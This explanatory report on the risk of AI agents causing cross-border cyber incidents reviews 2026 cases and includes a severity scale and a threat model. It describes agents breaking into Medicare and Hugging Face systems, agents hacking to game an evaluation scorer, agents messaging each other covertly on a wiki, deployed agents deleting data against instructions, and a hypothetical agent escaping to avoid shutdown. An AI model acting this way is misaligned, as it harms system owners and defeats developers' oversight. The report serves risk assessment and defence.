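# Could a misaligned or poorly governed AI system cause a cross-border cyber incident? How to assess the risk and the response

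## What is being asked, and the terms needed

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. The American company OpenAI was running the agent for internal training and evaluation. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on government papers, reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending, that nobody had picked the portal as a target, and that OpenAI's security team did not document the intrusion until August. The main questions now are how often misaligned or poorly governed AI systems will cause cross-border cyber incidents, how bad the incidents will get and how well developers and governments will handle them, rather than whether such an incident can happen.

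### What an AI agent is, and how it reaches the internet

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a web page or a database. It becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer), and lets it take many steps towards a task without a person approving each one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the word "scaffolding" for the code that feeds the model its inputs and carries its outputs to the tools.

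The model writes a request to fetch a web page, the scaffolding sends the actual web request, the page comes back as text, and the model reads it and writes the next request. The web request may come from a machine in a data centre or from an outside browsing service that fetches pages for the agent, and the website's operator often has no easy way to tell it from a human visitor's. Nobody reads most of these exchanges as they happen. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by later reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

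Developers normally train and evaluate models in a test environment, or sandbox, which is a set of computers isolated from everything else. The isolation can be partial, since a model learning to look things up needs some access to the web. That was the purpose in this case. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's explanation that such tasks train a model to find and interpret published information.

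### What counts as unauthorised access

Anyone may read a public web page, because the owner published it for that purpose. Access is unauthorised when a visitor reaches data or functions that the owner has not opened to that visitor. Cases are harder to classify when the owner meant to keep something private but left it accessible. OpenAI's review of its agents' activity at four Australian bodies covers the full range, from permitted to clearly unauthorised access.

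At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded aggregate statistics that appear to have been public. They also tried and failed to get past access controls. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool that sends working credentials to every visitor's browser, and retrieved configuration details and logs that an ordinary visitor would have no reason to see. Agents found an exposed access key to a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and survey totals. IT-Online reports that OpenAI considers it unclear how much of this the owner meant to be accessible. The clearest case is the Medicare portal, run by Services Australia, where a model obtained non-public access, ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

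Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing that last step as a decision to "scale the fence" after the portal had refused a request. He also called the contacts with the other three sites "entirely normal". He said this some days before OpenAI published its fuller account, and the phrase understates the use of a key that someone had left exposed.

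An AI agent's actions involve two permissions, one from whoever set the task and one from the owner of the affected system. An action on systems or data is out of scope if the task did not authorise it. Whether access is unauthorised depends only on the owner's permission. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote control of its own user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. Those changes were out of scope, but the agent had not intruded into someone else's system.

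An unauthorised action is not necessarily a crime. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report from Head Topics, the Medicare agent broke no current law. In the same report, the police said only that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not establish whether the agent's actions were legal.

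### Three causes

A system is misaligned when it pursues its task, or some other aim, in ways its developer and user did not intend. The term does not imply malice or an inner life. The standard example is the Medicare agent, which had to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent had trouble getting the figures and then took unauthorised actions to reach them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the official review, and its *Terms of Reference* use the same term, referring to "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task".

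A system is poorly governed when its developer or operator lacks adequate limits, monitoring, authority to stop it, or duties to report. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, lists the usual forms: excessive system access, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes an example. An engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a file containing one access token it needed, along with production passwords and other credentials. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent the contents to an external AI service each time, and for most of that period it was following its instructions. The finding comes from NordLayer, a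 security vendor with an interest in such findings, but the mechanism is ordinary.

The third cause is a directed attack, in which a person chooses the aim or the target and AI carries out some or all of the steps. An incident is undirected if no person chose the victim or ordered the intrusion. At the end of 2026, directed attacks are the more common worry among national cyber agencies. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers running ready-made hacking software on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* retells a case described by Microsoft, in which an agent went from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting secrets from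 a cloud service in five minutes. This single case does not establish a typical speed.

A victim can lose the same files in a directed attack or an undirected incident. This report separates the two mostly because directed attacks are an old risk, and AI makes them easier to carry out. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to leave hostile actors' goals largely unchanged but to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. Sanctions, prosecution and retaliation all presuppose a person with a goal. In an undirected incident no such person exists at the moment of intrusion, so any deterrence has to work on the developer or operator beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate makes the same distinction in its annual threat report. According to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, the report treats "the unintended actions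 of AI agents and model testing" as a new source of threat alongside malicious use. The directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations to make one named executive accountable for both.

### Why misalignment and poor governance usually occur together

An undirected intrusion requires an agent that will attempt unauthorized access and a system it can reach. Ezell and colleagues describe this in terms from accident investigation, which treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes. System factors, such as training and scaffolding, predispose an agent to fail. Contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools, trigger the failure. Together, these factors lead to the agent's error in understanding or deciding, which is the most immediate cause of the harm.

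The Medicare case fits this fairly well. The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had a hard question to answer and a working internet connection. When the portal refused it access, the agent treated the refusal as another obstacle to get past. Nobody at OpenAI noticed for almost two months, and the company then sent its warning, on 10 September, to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Only the agent's response to the refusal is misalignment in the strict sense. The missing safeguards, the open connection, the delay in noticing and the late warning are matters of governance, although the last two came after the intrusion and affected only the response to it.

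Calling an AI system "misaligned" places the fault in the model, while calling it "poorly governed" places the fault with the company. An OpenAI spokesperson described an incident purely as the company's models taking "actions we did not intend", which favors the company by leaving out its own part in the explanation.

Misalignment and poor governance can occur separately. Under good governance, a misaligned agent's attempt is blocked and logged, and outsiders will rarely hear of it. Poor governance can let even a well-behaved agent leak passwords for three weeks. The public mainly learns of cases that involve both problems, so the number of known intrusions is a poor measure of how often agents attempt them. Assessors therefore need to separate capability (what a system can do when it tries) from propensity (how often it does something unasked). Reports of blocked attempts would help them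 assess propensity. Australia has accepted a recommendation to consider time-bound reporting of both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that no such duty exists yet.

### What makes an incident cross-border

A cross-border cyber incident is unauthorised access to, or interference with, a computer system in a country other than the one where the AI system is developed or run. The relevant locations are those of the developer, the data centre where the model runs, the user who set the task, any servers that relay the traffic, and the victim.

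Suppose that a company in the United States develops an agent and runs it on rented machines in Ireland. A market research firm in Brazil asks the agent to compare medicine prices. The agent fetches its pages through a download service with servers in Singapore, and in the course of the task it enters a hospital purchasing database in Kenya. (The example is invented, but the relay is realistic: OpenAI's agents used third-party browsing and download services in their visits to the Australian health institute.)

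The hospital's logs show a visitor from Singapore. The download service can identify the customer that sent the request, if it kept records and is willing to look. That customer is the American developer, and only the developer can match the request to a particular run of the agent and see what task was behind it. The records of the run may be in Ireland. The Brazilian firm whose task led to the incident has its table of medicine prices and does not know that anything went wrong. Kenya can disconnect its own database, but it needs help from someone in America or Ireland to stop the agent.

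Technical attribution means finding out which system carried out an intrusion and whether a person directed it. Investigators must therefore work through at least three countries before they reach anyone who knows the answer. Legal attribution means treating conduct as that of a state under international law. International law also contains a debated duty of due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states.

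Some arrangements of the five are simpler, as in the Medicare case, where OpenAI was both developer and user. A relay abroad does not by itself make an incident cross-border. If the developer, data centre and victim are all in one country, routing traffic through Singapore changes little beyond the investigation. The worst arrangement for an investigator would be a rogue deployment, in which copies of a model run outside the control of the developer or authorised operator. The location of the data centre is then unknown, and there may be no company to contact.

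### A scale of severity

News reports use the same words, especially "breach" and "hack", for incidents of very different severity. A four-level scale based on what happened to the victim distinguishes them.

| Level | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact without access | Agents try to pass the access controls of a health statistics site and fail |
| 2 | Access without harm | An agent enters the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves internal files and aggregate figures |
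| 3 | Disruption or theft at one organisation | A thief copies the customer records of a health insurer |
| 4 | Disruption across many organisations, or of an essential service | Hospitals in a region lose their systems, or a power grid fails |

The scale does not measure intent, so a directed attack and an undirected incident with the same result get the same level. It also does not measure how close a case came to being worse.

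People will argue most over the line between levels 2 and 3. OpenAI first emailed Services Australia that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but later in September it publicly listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Copied credentials can give access to other systems, and someone could reasonably call copying them theft. Level 2 still seems right on present evidence, since OpenAI's review found no access to individuals' records and the government called the impact relatively minor. But that grade relies heavily on OpenAI's account of what it found, which OpenAI has already had to correct once.

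Level 3 covers incidents of very different sizes. Earlier Australian data thefts listed by Cyprus Mail affected about 900,000 customers of Origin Energy in 2026, 9.7 million at the insurer Medibank in 2022, and 12.9 million people at the prescription service MediSecure, which the breach eventually forced into administration. The Medicare intrusion is small by comparison. A possible level 3 case involving an AI agent is now before Spain's data protection agency. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agent allegedly logged in, discovered a vulnerability and then accessed personal data.

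A large number of victims is not enough to make an incident level 4. South Korea's financial regulator counted 40 hacking incidents at 37 financial companies in about five weeks of autumn 2026. These would be level 4 if one campaign had disrupted all the companies, but unrelated incidents would be 40 separate cases at lower levels. Eurasia Review also cautions against reading the count as 40 AI attacks. Official gradings do not match the scale exactly either. Of 1,831 reports to the British NCSC in the year to August 2026, 337 needed its support and it judged 80 "nationally significant", according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Some of those 80 may have hit a single important organisation, which would be level 3 here. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, requires actual harm and classes events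 that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. Databases built on this definition may therefore leave out most of levels 1 and 2.

The levels can also be stages of one intrusion. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attack can move rapidly from first compromise to theft, extortion or disruption. A criminal has a reason to keep going, but an AI agent looking for a statistic may have none once it finds the number. If so, the Medicare incident may have stayed at level 2 because the task was limited rather than because of any safeguard.

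### The steps of the assessment

Assessors start with the record of what has already happened, then set out the chain of events that leads from an AI system to a victim abroad. They test the system's capability and propensity, and check the developer's and operator's safeguards. They use those findings to estimate how likely an incident is and how much damage it could do. Finally, they consider technical attribution, the applicable law and how governments respond.

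## Establishing what has already happened

Nearly all the known undirected incidents date from the spring and summer of 2026. They happened while American developers were training or testing models, and most involve OpenAI. The table below lists them by the date of the activity, or by the date of disclosure where the activity date is not public.

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. RubyGems distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language, and RubyDoc.info builds documentation for them. DSEWiki is an almost disused German-language wiki for programmers. Transluce is a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, and the Nightingale Collective is a non-profit whose researchers found the wiki and RubyGems activity. METR and Redwood Research, also non-profits, examined the Hugging Face incident. The levels refer to the severity scale above, which runs from contact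 without access (1) to disruption across many organisations (4).

| Date (2026) | System | Developer's country | Victim and country | Crossed a border? | Level | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's Claude models | US | Three unnamed organisations | Unknown | At least 2 | Anthropic |
| From 11 May | OpenAI agents | US | RubyGems and RubyDoc.info | Unclear | 3 | Nightingale Collective; OpenAI in part |
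| 24 May to 2 July | OpenAI agents | US | DSEWiki, Germany or Austria | Yes | 1 | Nightingale Collective; OpenAI |
| 25 to 28 May | OpenAI agents | US | University of New Mexico library and Data USA, US | No | 1 | Transluce; OpenAI |
| 28 May and 9 June | Agents of unknown origin | Unknown | Library and Archives Canada | Yes, if the developer is American | 1 | Transluce; Canada's cyber security centre |
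| 17 June | Agents, apparently OpenAI's | US | Department of Education, US | No | 1 | Transluce; the department |
| 19 June | OpenAI agent | US | Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Yes | 2 | OpenAI; Services Australia in part |
| 20 to 21 June | OpenAI agents | US | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Yes | 1 | Transluce; OpenAI |
| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | US | Hugging Face, US | Not shown | 3 | OpenAI; Hugging Face; METR and Redwood in part |
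| Disclosed 9 September | Anthropic agents | US | Unnamed third party | Unknown | At least 2 | Anthropic |
| Disclosed September | OpenAI agents | US | New South Wales crime statistics bureau and a Victorian health system, Australia | Yes | 2 | OpenAI |
| Disclosed 25 September | OpenAI agents | US | Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau, US | No | None (public pages) | OpenAI |
| No date | Meta and OpenAI models in outside tests | US | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The developers |
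| No date | Google DeepMind model | US and UK | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press only |

Four of the incidents in the table certainly crossed a border, and three of those are Australian. None reaches level 4. The table covers only developers and their contractors, so it omits the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. In July, the institute's agents took unsanctioned action 19 times in 122 attempts, without success (Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*).

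The activity probably began before the date in the first row. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces agents in the public records of a web-scanning service back to 6 March. That day, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried more elaborate methods as each simpler one failed. The researchers also have weaker evidence from November 2025, but they are less sure that it involves the same agents.

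### The Medicare portal

The agent researching medical spending first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to parliamentary documents examined by Information Age. Researchers and academics use this site for aggregated figures. It runs separately from the rest of Medicare, on what Information Age describes as a legacy system.

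The agent began with routine requests for statistics, some of which the portal rejected. It then found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed files, created a small test file on the server and read it back.

The test file did no damage, but it is important for classifying the case. *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, an opinion piece in Thinkable Review, questions whether the agent did more than read published information. Reading alone would not have put a file on Medicare's server, so the doubt seems misplaced there, though it may hold for the other Australian sites.

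OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, of deleted data, or of continuing access. The agency's own security team confirmed on 15 September that the weakness existed. This independently confirms how the agent could have got in, but the rest of the public account, including what the agent did once inside, comes from OpenAI's review of its own logs. The Australian Signals Directorate has been helping with a forensic investigation, which could provide a second assessment.

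Early press reports dated the intrusion to 18 June, while the parliamentary documents dated it to 19 June. Both dates fit the same event, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra is 11 a.m. on 18 June in San Francisco.

The other discrepancy concerns the Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the documents, the agent failed there before it reached Medicare, but Cable and colleagues date the attempts they found to 20 and 21 June, at least a day after the Medicare intrusion. So agents approached the institute more than once, and probably more than one agent was working on Australian health questions that week. On the later occasion, the institute's firewall blocked them, and they fetched the file from a server the institute used to prepare changes to its site. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that the file was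 public anyway.

### Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to hack only practice targets inside an isolated test environment. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of what followed to an internal research model, which the company had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

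Agents first reached the public internet from the test environment on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could retrieve them. On 11 July agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems, and later that day one ran its own commands there for the first time. By the evening they had a channel to send further commands to machines they had entered. Around midnight they gained administrator-level access to one cluster (a group of machines under common management), and on 12 July they extended their control to other clusters and copied private data. On 13 July they reached the company's source code.

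The two figures people quote from this case measure different things. Agents ran code on 41 production machines, which run the live service. They took under 13 hours to get from running code on a single machine to administrator access across several clusters. The research model did most of the work of gaining that access. A GPT-5.6 agent also ran code on a production machine, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go much further.

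In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of them shared credentials and methods, and later agents could start from what earlier ones had left behind.

The incident is level 3 because the agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including a 16 MB archive of test material that they copied to a public page in encrypted form. They also altered a private repository as a probe, but the change never reached the live product. If they had put a harmful change into that product, Hugging Face's customers could also have become victims, and the incident might have reached level 4.

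Hugging Face was the main victim but not the only one. The agents used somebody's account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to store stolen material. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and worked from there. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. In September, OpenAI told ITPro that the Hugging Face case remained the most serious it had found (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

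Based on the public facts, this was mainly a domestic American incident. OpenAI is in San Francisco and Hugging Face, according to Thinkable Review, is a New York company. But a cross-border incident is defined by where the affected computers are, and OpenAI describes the 41 machines by function rather than location. Hugging Face also used several public cloud environments, and the people whose credentials and private data the agents took could live anywhere. It is quite possible that some victims were outside the United States, but nobody has shown that any were.

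It would be a mistake to discard the case for that reason.

No stage of the attack depended on the victim's country. The agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find material related to their tests there, and would presumably have gone to a company in Paris or Seoul for the same reason.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

The agents on DSEWiki had to look up answers to timed questions. They were supposed to only read the web, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on the wiki, mostly answers and tips. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May. A human moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and by 19 June agents were backing up pages because the moderator was deleting them in alphabetical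 order. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

Published counts of the edits range from 13,000 to 18,000, mostly because they cover different things. The agents made about 17,000 edits on DSEWiki over the whole period, about 13,000 of them in the week from 16 June. The 18,000 figure is a count of posts and appears to include other sites. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* gives "more than 15,000", which is consistent with 17,000. It also places the episode in May, but about three quarters of the edits came in that week of June.

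Anyone could edit the wiki, so posting there required no break-in. The harm was some weeks of clutter on a site that people had edited 20 times in the previous decade. The incident is in the table at level 1 because some agents also tried to impersonate an administrator. The site's users seem to have been mostly German and its servers Austrian, so it was abroad by either measure.

Other sites turned up within days. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. According to Fortune (2026), agents made close to 30 edits to one of them, a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. These finds show how widely the agents ranged, but most are too small to affect a risk assessment.

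RubyGems is the more serious of the two cases. From 11 May, agents created accounts there every two to three minutes and uploaded packages. The service had to close registration for four days, which is why the table puts the case at level 3. The packages mostly held web pages, many from British local councils, because the agents were using RubyGems as a makeshift browser.

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found that the agents had also run their own code through RubyDoc.info and tried to steal the keys that identify RubyGems users to the service. The researchers do not know whether the theft succeeded. In a statement reproduced in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, OpenAI confirms that its agents used the platform "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The statement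 may well describe the tasks accurately, but it does not mention the attempted theft.

Counts of the malicious packages also differ. Kitts and colleagues report hundreds on 11 May, while Infosecurity Magazine reports thousands, of which hundreds had "oai" in their name or author field. The larger number seems to cover the whole campaign. It is still an open question whether the incident crossed a border, because the British council pages were already public and the location of the affected servers is unclear.

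### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the cases went back to April and that one model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Anthropic did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any was abroad. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, in which its agents had accessed a third party's systems without authorisation.

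Much less is public about the other two companies. Engadget reports that agents from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests because Irregular, a firm that tests models for them, had misconfigured an environment. OpenAI also reports, in its post on outside evaluations, that a misconfigured environment let models reach the public internet. The evidence on Google is thinner still. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg's *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* lists Google's DeepMind among developers whose models have carried out hacks. That is a good reason to ask Google what happened, but not enough to assign a severity level.

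### Government websites in the United States and Canada

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. The agents read only public information. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that OpenAI found no use of the regulator's credentials, no changes to its data and no sign of a compromise. The disclosure drew attention mainly because of the Australian news that same week.

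The Department of Education case is a little more serious. On 17 June, agents sent its civil rights data site more than 200,000 requests, including one crude attempt to get past the site's normal filters. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) matched the requests to a question from a public test of web research. The question was which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment.

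The Canadian case involved divorce records from 1905 to 1911. An archive service recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on two days, and 13 of them contained attacks, all of which apparently failed. Canada's cyber security centre saw no indication of a compromise, according to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*. Cable and colleagues think the methods resemble those of OpenAI's agents but do not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. If the agents were OpenAI's, Canada is the third country whose government they tried to hack, along with Australia and the United States.

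### Why the incidents are hard to count

The public has usually learned who was responsible for these incidents only months after they began. It took 123 days for the RubyGems attack, 103 for the wiki, 100 for the Department of Education attempt and 96 for the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion sooner, on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began. But Hugging Face had noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe, and did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

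A count made on 1 September would therefore have included Hugging Face and Anthropic's first three cases but missed Medicare, the wiki, RubyGems and the Department of Education, even though those incidents were over by then. The same applies to a count made now, so a lack of reported incidents in October and November would be weak evidence that developers have fixed the problem, especially since Cable and colleagues saw similar activity as late as 16 September.

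Much of the evidence also comes from the companies whose systems were at fault. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is detailed and often unflattering, and several of the facts above would be unknown without it. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside review by METR and Redwood, which covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

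OpenAI also decided what counted as an incident. It treated Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it within a day of making the connection. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explains that the company treated the wiki as a case of misalignment and did not disclose it. Willison cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI has since said that it needs to expand its disclosure of misalignment.

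OpenAI's many rows in the table may partly reflect how visible its agents were. They put "oai" in package names and left messages on public pages, where volunteers could search for them. If another developer's agents behaved the same way but left fewer traces, and the developer published nothing, it would not appear in the table.

The outside researchers also have incomplete evidence. Cable and colleagues worked from public scans, and on 14 June agents tried to register an account with the scanning service that would have let them run private scans. "Failed" in the table therefore means that no success is visible, and some level 1 cases may belong at a higher level.

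Loose wording, by contrast, inflates the count of intrusions. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports on more than ten further websites where agents had communicated, but says the behaviour "did not amount to hacking". Adding those sites to a list of intrusions would roughly double its length with cases closer to spam. OpenAI has also told "dozens" of organisations that its agents may have affected them, but as Huamani and Burke (2026) point out in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, a notification does not mean that there was a security incident.

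The hardest problem is that many of the incidents are not independent. If Engadget is right about Irregular, one contractor's mistake led to cases at three developers. Counting these as three separate containment failures would then exaggerate how often containment fails, although each developer would still have failed to check its supplier.

OpenAI's own cases also overlap. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian health institute to the agents that used the wiki. The agents on RubyGems fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The Department of Education attempt, the Medicare intrusion, the attempts on the health institute and most of the wiki edits happened between 16 and 22 June. The wiki activity and the related scans then stopped on the same day. The most likely explanation is one large programme of web-research training or testing, which OpenAI then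 halted or changed. Nobody has publicly shown that the Medicare agent belonged to it, though the date and the kind of task fit.

On that reading, three causes account for most of the table: OpenAI's web-research runs, its July hacking evaluations and the misconfigured environment at Irregular. Anthropic's fourth case and Google's may add one or two more. Three to five causes in about half a year is a much smaller sample than fourteen rows, so any estimate of frequency is rough. This grouping also implies that one bad training run can reach victims in several countries within a week.

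## Setting out the chain from an AI system to a victim abroad

Three to five causes in half a year are too few to extrapolate from, so an assessor also has to work out how an incident could happen. Security specialists call this threat modelling. They start from a bad outcome, list the conditions it requires, and look for evidence on each. If any one condition reliably fails, the outcome cannot happen.

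An undirected cross-border incident has six conditions:

1. Ability: the system can carry out the intrusion.
2. Inclination: it attempts one although nobody asked.
3. Reach: it can connect to the internet.
4. Exposure: a victim has a weakness the system can find.
5. No timely stop: neither the developer nor the victim interrupts it.
6. Foreign victim: the affected computer is in another country.

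### The evidence on each condition

Attacks directed by people are evidence of what an AI system can do, because the technical work is the same whoever picks the victim. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Because the group had already chosen its victims, an assessor cannot use the case to judge whether an AI system would be inclined to attack without such direction.

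The most direct evidence on inclination comes from a reconstruction of the Medicare case in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models on them. Five models entered the restricted area of the imitation portal in 14 of 15 sessions. They did so in none of the 30 control sessions, but that result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers designed the controls so that even a reckless agent could do no harm. The imitation was also easier to enter than the original, because a sign-in saved in the browser opened the restricted area, whereas the real agent had to find a technical weakness. The result therefore shows that these models will readily enter areas they should not, but it doesn't show how many would break in.

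An AI agent's access to outside systems can almost be assumed. Customers buy agents partly for their ability to use the web, and some training requires web access. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to seal.

An agent needs to find only one weak system, so exposure depends on how many it tries. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that layered defences work partly because conventional automated attacks all follow the same script, so one patch can stop every copy. An agent that changes its approach at each step weakens that advantage.

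OpenAI and the Australian government could each have stopped the Medicare agent, but neither did. OpenAI noticed in August, and Cyprus Mail reports that the Australian investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed its intruders before OpenAI did. Detection is probably the condition that people can change fastest. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research suggesting that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success.

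The victim's location affects who must investigate an intrusion and under which law, but not whether the intrusion happens. The Medicare agent's victim was in Australia because the agent was working on a question about Australia. For agents doing web research, the share of foreign victims should roughly follow the share of questions about foreign countries.

### A test or training run that spills out

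In this scenario, a developer runs a new model before release, with some safeguards switched off or not yet built. The model may be the company's most capable. Its tasks are hard and occasionally impossible, which makes it more likely to try to score without doing them as intended.

In the Hugging Face incident, according to METR, the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given broken tasks by mistake. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get round this check. METR understands that OpenAI had never built it.

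Wang and colleagues tested how unauthorised cooperation between AI agents begins, using 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Half of the agents had a task they could not finish, and a line in their configuration mentioned a shared message board. Eleven of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help there. When the line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In another version, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted even though the researchers had forbidden messages between workers, but that version also included a sentence about scoring that the original reports lack. No agent attacked anybody, but the runs suggest that unauthorised cooperation can begin without a particularly powerful or persistent model.

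This scenario has occurred several times. The Medicare intrusion met all six conditions, and Hugging Face met at least the first five.

### A deployed agent that oversteps an ordinary task

Here a customer gives a finished AI agent an everyday job, such as tidying a mailbox or fixing a bug. The agent has internet access and often the customer's credentials, and the developer may not be monitoring it.

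Wang and colleagues studied 199 AI agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Among all 199 incidents, those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, although growing press interest may account for some of the increase. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing without permission. An email assistant that had been told only to suggest deletions lost track of that instruction and deleted more than 200 messages.

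The victims in these examples were the agents' own users, and the agents did not need to break in because they already had access. Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 cases. To cause a cross-border incident, an agent has to leave its user's systems and enter a stranger's. Of the 27 incidents that Wang and colleagues classify as agents leaving their scope, 21 arose in developers' evaluation environments and belong to the previous scenario.

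Deployed agents often overstep, but no public case clearly shows one breaking into a stranger's system abroad on its own initiative. The complaint before Spain's data protection agency could become the first such case if it turns out that nobody directed the agent and that the agent and the victim were in different countries.

### A rogue deployment that sustains itself

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent inside a developer's research systems that infers an upcoming evaluation may lead to its shutdown. It escapes and accumulates computing power, money and other resources. The operator of any foreign system it enters along the way would be a cross-border victim.

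In this scenario, the agent also needs computers that nobody will switch off, a way to pay for or steal them, and the means to stay hidden. A rogue deployment has to escape notice, or survive being noticed, for as long as it lasts, whereas the Medicare agent had to escape notice for about an hour.

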